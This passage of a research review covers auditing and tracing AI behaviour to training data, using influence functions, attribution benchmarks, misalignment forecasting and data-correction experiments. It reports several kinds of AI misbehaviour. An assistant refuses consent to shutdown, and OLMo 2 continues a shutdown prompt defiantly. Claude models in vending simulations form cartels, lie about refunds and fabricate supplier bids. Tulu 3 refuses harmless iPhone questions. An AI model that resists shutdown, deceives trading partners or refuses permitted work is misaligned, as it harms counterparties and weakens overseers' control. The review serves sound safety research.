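Nobody can try every possible text, so their program, SALVE, first puts 128 adjustable lists of numbers where the words of the prompt would go and tunes them on the data, much as training would tune weights. It then prompts the model to write out its system prompt. The model writes one sentence at a time, and after each sentence the program keeps the four drafts that make the data most probable.

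Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number sequences generated by models that had been instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt SALVE recovered named the right animal. One of these prompts described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the datasets and proposed its own prompts, it did not name the animal in any of 20 runs.

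SALVE also recovered the trait from some datasets that had failed to pass it on to a student under the usual training. It detects what the data contains, which a particular training run may not teach. For an auditor, a false alarm of this kind is safer than a missed trait. The proof covers only data that the same model wrote under a hidden prompt. In practice, SALVE also described the trait correctly in sets of real preference data that the researchers had selected to encourage flattery or misalignment. Nobody has shown that it would work on data such as insecure code, where there may be no hidden prompt to find.

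### Forecasting failures before training

In the study by Ye and colleagues, everyone knew that each dataset caused one of eight behaviours, whereas a real auditor does not know whether anything is wrong. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a test closer to a real audit in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. This gave them more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular failure clearly more common. An increase counted only if it was larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model.

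The researchers reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, where the correct answer was yes about 22% of the time. Frontier models that only read 100 examples and gave a probability did badly. Their chance of ranking a failure that appeared above one that did not was between 0.48 and 0.65, while guessing would give 0.5. Models asked to forecast how training would affect them scored 0.448.

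Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the job. A model with search tools samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any corrupting patterns. From this report, a second reading scores how deliberately the data pushes towards the failure in question (γ). The highest such score across all the failures measures how corrupting the data is in general (*B*). The other two inputs are how often this failure appeared in earlier training runs (α) and how often the model already shows it (*b*). A standard formula, fitted to results from weaker models, turns these into a probability:

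p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)))

This forecaster scored 0.801 on the same measure. Its probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134. Answering 22% every time would give an error of about 0.17.

The formula relies almost entirely on *B*, so the forecast is mostly a judgment of how bad the dataset is overall. That suits emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad example causes many kinds of bad behavior. It would probably give little warning of a narrow problem, such as bad advice on houseplants. Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. They measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to those may not match what it does in conversation. When they used the forecasts to filter data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

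### Are these effects just ordinary learning?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model applies what it has learned more strongly to questions that more closely resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they ran models on a set of harmful training examples, averaged the activations, and measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the models gave more malicious answers to the nearer questions. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also supports this view. In most cases, misalignment grew steadily as the model's error on the training data fell, as one would expect if the model was learning misalignment from that data.

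The correlation makes distance look like a somewhat better predictor than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Distance also did not predict the effect of adding a random token to the end of a question, which could considerably change how malicious the answers were.

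Their other experiments weaken the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. Models instructed to be evil did not consistently show the pattern with distance. They also removed a "misalignment direction" from the activations of a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the direction found in that model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. Auditors should therefore be careful about screening every dataset with a single "misalignment" vector.

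If Li and colleagues are right, the effects follow rules, but a person can't apply those rules just by reading the data, because they depend on distances between activations. The format of the data also matters. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, along with similar changes to other datasets, cut misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues' method also doesn't identify which harmless-looking datasets will cause trouble, because it starts with data that researchers already know is harmful and predicts which questions will bring out the harm.

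### Trying it on a small scale

The remaining option is to train a model on the data and see what happens. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that makes such trials more useful. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one subject, and measured how often the models did the same in others. If *p* is the rate in the subject of the training data and *q* the rate in another subject, then

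Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.8 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. At 84% for medicine, the figure for repairs would be 62%.

For each pair of subjects, all five models fell close to the same line. Changing the length or speed of training mostly moved a model along the line. An auditor who knows the line can therefore test a model in one subject and estimate the risk in the others. The estimates were good for flattery in a model not used to fit the line (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and rougher for unsafe advice (0.67). But the auditor needs *p*, which comes from testing the trained model, not from reading the data. The line also changes if training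 adjusts only some layers. For unsafe advice, it was less steep when training changed only the last three layers than when it changed only the first three, so how widely the effect of the same examples spreads can depend on which weights are trained.

A trial on a small model takes little compute, and work by Ye and colleagues suggests that it would often be informative, since 82% of their datasets had the same effect on a model eight times as large. However, they had selected those datasets for their effect on the small model. The 82% therefore shows that an effect seen in a small model is usually worth taking seriously, but not how often a dataset that leaves the small model unchanged will alter a larger one. Chen and colleagues also gave frontier models the results of training weaker models on the same data, but the frontier models' forecasts were still worse than those of the team's own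 forecaster.

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, a cautious developer can screen the examples in the dataset, train a small model on them, and then train and test the full-size model. If a side effect appears at any stage, someone still has to find out which examples caused it.

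## Can a model's behaviour be traced back to particular training examples?

The most direct way to find out whether a training example caused a behaviour is to remove the example, train the model again and compare the two models. Training data attribution methods try to estimate the result of that comparison without retraining. They score each training example by how much it contributed to a particular output, so an auditor investigating a bad answer gets a ranked list of documents to read.

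The direct method is not feasible for a language model's whole training set. Testing each of OLMo 2's documents once would take 3.2 billion training runs. Even a single comparison would be hard to interpret, because one web page probably changes the model less than random variation between training runs does. Researchers therefore average over several runs, or keep the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed.

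### Estimating the effect of one example

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from statistics into deep learning. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly less in training, without retraining it. Researchers then extrapolate from that small change to estimate the effect of removing the example completely.

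The derivation is easiest to follow in a model with a single weight, θ. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the model's error on example *i*, and Lᵢ′(θ) the slope of that error, or how fast it rises as θ rises. Training looks for the θ with the lowest total error. At that point the slopes of all the examples cancel out:

L₁′(θ) + L₂′(θ) + … + Lₙ′(θ) = 0

If someone removes example *k*, the remaining slopes add up to −Lₖ′(θ) instead of zero, so θ has to move. The distance depends on the curvature *H*, which is how much the total slope changes when θ moves by one unit. To bring the total slope back to zero, θ must move by about

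δ ≈ Lₖ′(θ) / H

An auditor usually cares about an output *f* more than about the weight itself. Multiplying by the slope of the output gives

change in output ≈ f′(θ) · Lₖ′(θ) / H

A network has many weights, so each slope becomes a list with one entry per weight, called a gradient. The curvature becomes a table with a row and a column for every weight, called the Hessian, and multiplying by its inverse takes the place of dividing by *H*:

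change in output ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹∇Lₖ

A small example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose we fit the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and count half the squared distance as the error. The best θ is

(1·1 + 2·2 + 3·6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14 ≈ 1.643

The other two points lie exactly on y = x, so removing the third lowers θ to 1. To estimate this change, we start from the full model, which predicts 4.929 at x = 3, or 1.071 too low. The slope of the error there is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214, and the curvature is 1² + 2² + 3² = 14. The estimated change is −3.214/14 = −0.230, which gives a θ of 1.413. Removing the point lowers the prediction at x = 4 from 6.57 to 4, but the formula estimates 5.65.

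The estimated change has the right direction but is only 36% of the true change. The formula assumes that the curvature stays at 14, but removing the third point subtracts 9 and leaves 5. Dividing by 5 instead gives −3.214/5 = −0.643, exactly the true change. A point's share of the curvature, here 9/14, is called its leverage.

| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated change in θ | Actual change in θ |
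|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | +0.046 | +0.049 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | +0.184 | +0.257 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | −0.230 | −0.643 |

In a model like this one, the estimate is always too small, because it equals the true effect multiplied by 1 − leverage. The error is slight for ordinary points but large for unusual ones, which may be the examples an auditor is looking for. It can also change the ranking of examples by influence. In an illustration from *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), the formula ranked one point first, but removing the point with the highest leverage changed the prediction most.

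Recalculating the curvature without the removed example solves the problem for a straight line. Statisticians have studied such corrections since at least 1981, according to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025). The paper estimates the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the corrected figures for its members. The formula researchers usually apply to language models omits this correction.

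### From handwritten digits to 52 billion parameters

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple model without hidden layers, trained on 55,000 images to recognise handwritten digits. They chose a test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then removed each of these images in turn and retrained the model, and the actual effects closely matched the estimates.

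That model meets the formula's assumptions because it has a single best setting of its weights and training reaches it. Neural networks usually have many settings that are about equally good, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian is also enormous. It would have about 16 million entries for ALVINN's 3,994 weights and about 2.7 × 10²¹ for a model with 52 billion weights.

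In 2022 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed datamodels, which don't use the formula. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a simple equation that predicts an output from the list of examples included. Each run provides some information about every example, but the method still requires a lot of training. The same work introduced the linear datamodeling score, now the usual test of an attribution method. Researchers remove a random portion of the data, often 1%, retrain, and record how the output changes. They repeat this with other random portions and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the results correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

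In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the influence-function formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They treated each layer separately and approximated its part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

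In one test case, Grosse and colleagues examined a reply from an AI assistant that had been told it was about to be shut down. The assistant refused to consent and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about unrelated subjects, including Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that this kind of role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning.

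That would be reassuring, but Grosse and colleagues did not check whether removing the passages would have changed the reply. Earlier work had shown that influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly in neural networks. They instead approximate the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one example slightly better while keeping its weights and other outputs close to where they were. Grosse and colleagues showed that their shortcut estimates this effect well, but left open how closely the adjustment resembles training.

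### How well do the estimates predict retraining?

For small training jobs, the best current method predicts the results of retraining almost perfectly. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by applying back-propagation to the whole training run as well as to the network. Working backwards through the run, it calculates at each step how the final output would have changed if each example had counted slightly more, then adds up the results.

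MAGIC scored 0.96 in a test that removed random 1% portions of a small image classifier's training data, while earlier methods scored about 0.25. Another test used Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights. MAGIC scored 0.97 on that test, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

The method explains a single training run, with its starting weights and the order of its examples held fixed, which suits an auditor examining a single model. But the training procedure must respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures need some adjustment first. Tracing each output also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is manageable for a single output of the image classifier, which takes 15 minutes on one graphics processor, but tracing a thousand outputs would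 take as much computation as several thousand training runs.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce that computation by measuring combinations of outputs in each backward pass. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 pieces of text and studied 500 outputs. Using far fewer passes made the results much less accurate. The score fell from 0.995 with a separate pass for every output to 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50.

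Tracing behaviour back to pretraining data is much harder. For *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 1.38 billion parameters on up to 18 billion tokens. Their method keeps the model's weights fixed and learns small adjustments to its activations that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data. It then looks for a short list of examples that would account for all those effects. On the largest model, this took 9.9 hours on a single graphics processor.

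| Method | Model and training | Computing needed | Score with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | 3–5 training runs per output | 0.97 |
| Sketched version | 92 million parameters, fine-tuning | 50 backward passes for 500 outputs | 0.39 |
| STRIDE | 1.38 billion parameters, pretraining | 9.9 hours for 500 outputs | 0.17 |

Dagli and colleagues' method had the highest rank correlations of any they tested on pretraining, between 0.16 and 0.18. At the largest size, ranking documents by their similarity to the test text scored 0.13. A rank correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranks. Part of the shortfall may come from randomness in the retrained models, which no method could predict, but a score that low gives little reason to trust an explanation of any one output. For example, they prompted OLMo 2 with the beginning of a sentence about humans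 trying to shut it down, and the model continued it defiantly. Their method traced this output to advice for federal contractors on what to do during a government shutdown. The shared word makes that explanation possible, but the match could be a coincidence.

Even MAGIC's near-perfect scores only measure how well it predicts the combined effect of removing a random portion of the data, not how well it handles a single unusual example. MAGIC is "exact" in the sense that it finds the exact effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, which in the case of the three points also leads to 1.413. The effect of a large change isn't just the effect of a tiny one scaled up, which is also why MAGIC's scores fall when researchers remove a larger share of the data.

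### Do the top-ranked examples contain the right thing?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested attribution in a way closer to how an auditor would use it. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set with every sentence that had a certain property removed. If only the first model learned the corresponding grammar rule or fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of those sentences were among the ten that an influence method ranked highest.

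The results depended heavily on the subject. For the grammar rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the right construction. For words like "himself" and "herself", the figure was at most 30%, although an ordinary keyword search got 100%. For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, it was at most 35%.

Some of the apparent misses were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, but a model may well get better at answering "Paris" just by seeing Paris mentioned often. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, so the test could use just 52 facts from one collection of texts and 261 from the other.

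The test also favoured the method, because the main ranking compared each sentence's influence on a correct answer with its influence on a matching wrong answer. Auditors often have no such pair, and without it the ranking was much less useful for two of the four grammar rules. The models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text.

Attribution works better on errors inserted deliberately. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes training models on data containing false facts, such as ones in which Canada replaced Italy. Retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name made the false answers less common, and the reduction was larger when the examples were ranked by attribution methods than by the simpler baselines.

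Dagli and colleagues planted test problems in the fine-tuning data of a small model, which then solved 82–90% of them. An established influence method retrieved 62% of the planted copies, and adding their own method raised this to 74%. A text-similarity method found more, but it found copies of problems the model had memorised (90%) about as often as copies of problems it had not (94%). It was therefore detecting identical text, whether or not that text had affected the model. OLMoTrace's word-for-word matches have the same limitation.

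### "Is 5+8=13?"

Ranking training examples one by one may be the wrong approach if a fault comes from a pattern across thousands of them. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for the pattern. In their account, developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, or chunks, each meant to teach something specific. A chunk also has accidental features, such as a style of question that is rare elsewhere in the data, and the model may learn to treat those features as a cue for the behaviour the chunk teaches.

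When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it answered, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a tendency to contradict the user. Similarly, when someone wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 responded as if the message were a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

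The program that found such failures, SURF, needs no access to a model's weights or training data. It starts from a written description of a fault, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right, and a large pool of short descriptions of questions, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, SURF draws up to five question descriptions at a time and has a language model write a question that fits them all. The model under test answers, and another model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. Question descriptions that produced high scores are more likely to be drawn in the next round. A typical run tries 360 questions in each of up to 20 rounds.

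Murray and colleagues ran SURF on models from late 2025 and kept 75 outputs for each combination of model and fault. Of the kept outputs, 52% from Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user, as did 9% from Opus 4.5 and 85% from Tulu 3. SURF searches for the worst cases, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Most of the faults were repeatable, though, and still appeared in tens of percent of the answers when the researchers reworded the top questions in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version.

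### How TURF finds a cause

A second program, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. Murray and colleagues used it on Tulu 3 because the Allen Institute for AI has published all of that model's post-training data. TURF examines about 940,000 questions, each paired with an example answer, from the first stage of post-training. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each question and ten of each answer. TURF represents each description as a list of numbers, as SoftMatcha 2 does with words, and sorts the question descriptions into 25,000 groups by similarity.

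SURF had found that Tulu 3 sometimes wrote computer code in reply to formally worded questions that had nothing to do with programming. TURF traces a failure like this in four steps:

1. One model describes the bad answer without knowing what is wrong with it. A second model, which does know, picks out the descriptions most responsible for the fault, such as "provides extensive code examples".
2. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of answers in the training data.
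3. It looks up the questions that go with those answers and counts how often each group of question descriptions occurs among them.
4. It then takes the features of the question that caused the failure and reports the one with the highest count.

The first model isn't told what the fault is, because a model that knew would tend to write something useless, such as "didn't follow instructions". For the unwanted code, the winning feature was highly formal and elaborate vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for example, occurs about 2,000 times in Tulu 3's data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single collection of coding exercises.

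That extra check matters because TURF does not adjust its counts for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a feature that appears in most questions could rank first for that reason alone. TURF also finds only a correlation between questions and answers, so its result is a hypothesis about the cause.

Other faults had equally mundane explanations. Tulu 3 sometimes wrongly named the Allen Institute as the maker of other companies' models, after training on just 220 questions about its own identity. It also refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples in which the assistant declined to give that phone's technical details.

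One fault in Tulu 3's training data lowered its score on mathematics. In a collection that made up 6.8% of the data, many questions used LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the answers used SymPy, a Python library. Tulu 3 cannot run SymPy, so it makes up the results. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

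### Removing and balancing the examples

Murray and colleagues then tested some of these explanations by changing the data and retraining. This is the ideal experiment that attribution started from, applied to a group of examples. It was feasible because they only had to repeat part of the post-training.

The clearest case, similar to the one with 5+8, comes from Tulu 3. Its training data includes CoCoNot, a collection of about 11,000 questions that teach the model to challenge users' mistakes. In around 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something that person didn't invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the example answer rejects the claim. Tulu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked for the date.

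The researchers trained models with different numbers of these rejections and of added examples that accepted a true claim. Removing rejections made the models deny fewer true claims, and so did adding acceptances. In every case the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, as the examples were meant to teach them to do. Leaving out all of CoCoNot reduced false denials further. The 250 questions about inventions were therefore only part of the cause, and their effect depended on what else was in the data.

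A second experiment concerned the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Jiang and colleagues had also linked to a particular format of mathematics question. Murray and colleagues found the pattern in more than 100,000 examples. When a question had two numbered parts, the answer contained the phrase 93% of the time. After they deleted the phrase from all these answers, a model trained on the edited data never used it. When they mixed answers with and without the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the mixture.

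These experiments are better evidence of a cause than any influence score because they involved retraining the models. But they cover only a few of the faults that TURF explained, mostly harmless ones with an obvious cue in the question.

### Effects that many examples share

If several examples contain the same information, removing any one may change very little. Suppose the dataset with three points contained (3, 6) twice. Then θ would be 41/23, or about 1.783. Removing one copy lowers it to 1.643, a change of 0.14. Removing both lowers it to 1, a change of 0.78, more than five times as much. An auditor who tested the copies one at a time and added up the effects would badly underestimate their combined effect.

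*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark that varies one property of the training text at a time, and reports that repetition, which is common across web pages, and distracting text both make attribution less accurate. Grosse and colleagues found that a minority of passages had far more influence than the rest, but that the total influence was still spread over many passages. A list of the ten most influential passages is therefore only a sample of the evidence, and the auditor has to judge what those passages have in common.

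Even if training examples are ranked perfectly by their influence on a behaviour, a person reading the top ones may not be able to see how they caused it. For the student model that picked up a liking for owls, the ten most influential examples would be lists of numbers that don't mention owls.

### Later stages of training

The assistant that refused to be shut down had been fine-tuned, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influences only for pretrained models. They could find passages from which the model might have learned how such a character talks. Fine-tuning may better explain why the assistant took on that character.

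Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tulu 3's example answers, but the finished model had since been trained on preferences between answers and then by reinforcement learning. They compared versions saved after each stage and found that some of the accidental habits grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear. They could not find a rule that predicted which habits would strengthen and which would weaken, and their retraining experiments did not include the full reinforcement learning.

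Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what removing an example would mean. Deleting one of the model's early attempts at a task and rerunning the training would change much of the later data. An influence score calculated as if the rest of the data stayed fixed would leave out these changes.

### Models whose data is closed

Nobody has publicly traced Haiku's answer about 5+8 to its training data. *Chunky Post-Training* has some authors at Anthropic, but it traces failures only in Tulu 3. The questions about inventions show how a habit like Haiku's could arise, and Anthropic could search its own data for something similar.

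People outside the company can only vary the question and see how the model answers. Murray and colleagues tried dozens of versions of a similar sum, 20 times each. Haiku wrongly said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers saw no clear pattern in which wordings produced the error. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made failures of this general kind much less common in Claude models, but the cause is still unknown.

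## Can bad behaviour be corrected by changing the training data?

Developers can change training data by removing examples, reweighting them (making them count for more or less), adding new ones, or relabelling them (changing the recorded answers). These changes don't affect a finished model until developers retrain it on the revised data.

The three points used earlier to explain influence functions, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), show how these operations compare. If point *i* counts *wᵢ* times, the best slope for the line y = θx is

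θ = (w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + w₃x₃y₃) / (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + w₃x₃²)

Suppose the 6 is a mistake and the slope should be 1.

| Change to the data | Slope θ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.643 |
| Remove (3, 6) | 1 |
| Count (3, 6) half as much | 1.474 |
| Add one correct point, (3, 3) | 1.391 |
| Add ten copies of (3, 3) | 1.087 |
| Relabel (3, 6) as (3, 3) | 1 |

Removing or relabelling the bad point corrects the slope completely, but somebody has to find it first. Adding correct points reduces the error even if nobody finds the bad one, but doesn't eliminate it. A neural network has enough weights to fit the old and new examples at once, so when correct examples are added, it may learn the new answer but still give the old one in situations that resemble the old examples.

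### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Part of Claude Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and on resisting other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

The effects showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by the company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them, manages stock and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

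According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and did neither of the other two things, but it was also much worse at business.

| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
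| "Max" effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| "High" effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |

Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's lower balances to these two weaknesses. Removing training in business and in resisting cheats would be expected to cause both.

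They probably do not explain the whole loss, because the gap between the models was much smaller at "High" effort. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At "Max" effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of events more than twice as often and may have forgotten more. It also left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, which looks more like forgetfulness than gullibility.

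The removal may also have done harm outside business. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. When the models operated a computer with reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 4.7. In a web browser, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.8 (31.5%) than against Opus 4.7 (40.0%), though the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. These results do not show whether the missing training caused the differences.

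Anthropic explains the removal in a few sentences. It says there that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect alignment, but not how it traced the dishonesty to this one, how much of the dishonesty the training caused, or whether it trained a version of Opus 4.7 without it for comparison. Outsiders can only compare two released models that may differ in many other ways.

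The training could have rewarded lying even if nobody meant to teach it. In a negotiation scored on profit, for example, a false claim about a rival's lower price can raise the score. An auditor who read a description of the training ("business skills", "robustness") would have had little reason to object.

Opus 4.8's better conduct also did not always come from good motives. In one run, it considered whether somebody might report it for collusion, decided the rules allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused unethical actions, it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it would do in a real business.

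### The dishonesty returns

When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical. The results of the next two models in Andon Labs' simulations suggest that this is difficult.

The first was Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could control the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally prone to collusion would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

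Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. Even allowing for the number of emails, it proposed or arranged coordination more than twice as often. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later pursued it as "market stabilization".

Anthropic does not say in its account of the tests whether the business training had returned. That training may have caused the behaviour again, or some other part of the training may have produced similar behaviour.

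The second model was Claude Opus 5. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that it set a record average balance of $11,182 in Vending-Bench while fabricating supplier bids. Yet Opus 5 was the most aligned model Anthropic had tested so far in its own automated audit, which ran about 3,200 investigations. Both results can be right, because a broad audit averages over many kinds of situation, and lying to a supplier helps the model in only some of them.

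A model can succeed in business without being dishonest. Fable 5 lied and still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in the five Arena runs and finished ahead of Fable 5. But removing the business training from Opus 4.8 took away useful skills along with the dishonesty. It also did not protect later models, because each comes from a new training run in which it can learn the same habit again.

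### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Anthropic's two models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models that differed only in their training documents about AI.

They wanted to test an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that has learned from them may behave the same way when someone tells it that it is an AI assistant. The influence that Grosse and colleagues traced to the story about Hal supported this idea, but they had not tested it by retraining.

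Tice and colleagues pretrained the four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on about 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister intelligent machines. This removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. The remaining two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well.

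The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each described a situation and offered two actions. The bad one would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had other language models write thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. The other 1,503 had no such documents, so the researchers could see whether the effects would spread to them.

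| Pretraining data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even though the unwanted documents were still in the training data. Doing both worked about as well as only adding good examples. This is convenient for developers because writing good examples is easier than finding every bad one among billions of documents.

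Each question had two options, so choosing at random would give the bad action half the time. The model trained on unfiltered data chose it only slightly less often than that. The added documents therefore mostly gave the model a preference for the good action where it had hardly any, and did not reverse a strong tendency to misbehave.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This narrowed but did not remove the differences between them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

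The model trained with extra documents about bad behaviour did worse than the model with unfiltered data before post-training, but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily when the model has seen a lot of it. In other experiments, they found that some ways of adding such documents did cause lasting harm. Someone who judged the data only by how unpleasant it was could therefore have wrongly predicted that the final model would behave worse.

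Post-training also made the best model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and requests for dangerous help, while their test was about deception and power-seeking.

Adding the documents did little harm to the models' abilities, lowering average scores on seven tests by at most four percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could try different versions without repeating all of the pretraining.

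But the test was a multiple-choice quiz, and the training data had included practice with that format. The good documents described situations much like those in the test, and even the other 1,503 questions came from the same kind of source. The reported margins of error cover different wordings of the prompt, not repeated training runs. A model that picks the honest answer from two options might still lie to a supplier after months of running a simulated business. The experiment is strong evidence that documents about AI affect how a model answers questions about AI, but weaker evidence about how it would act with real tools and money.

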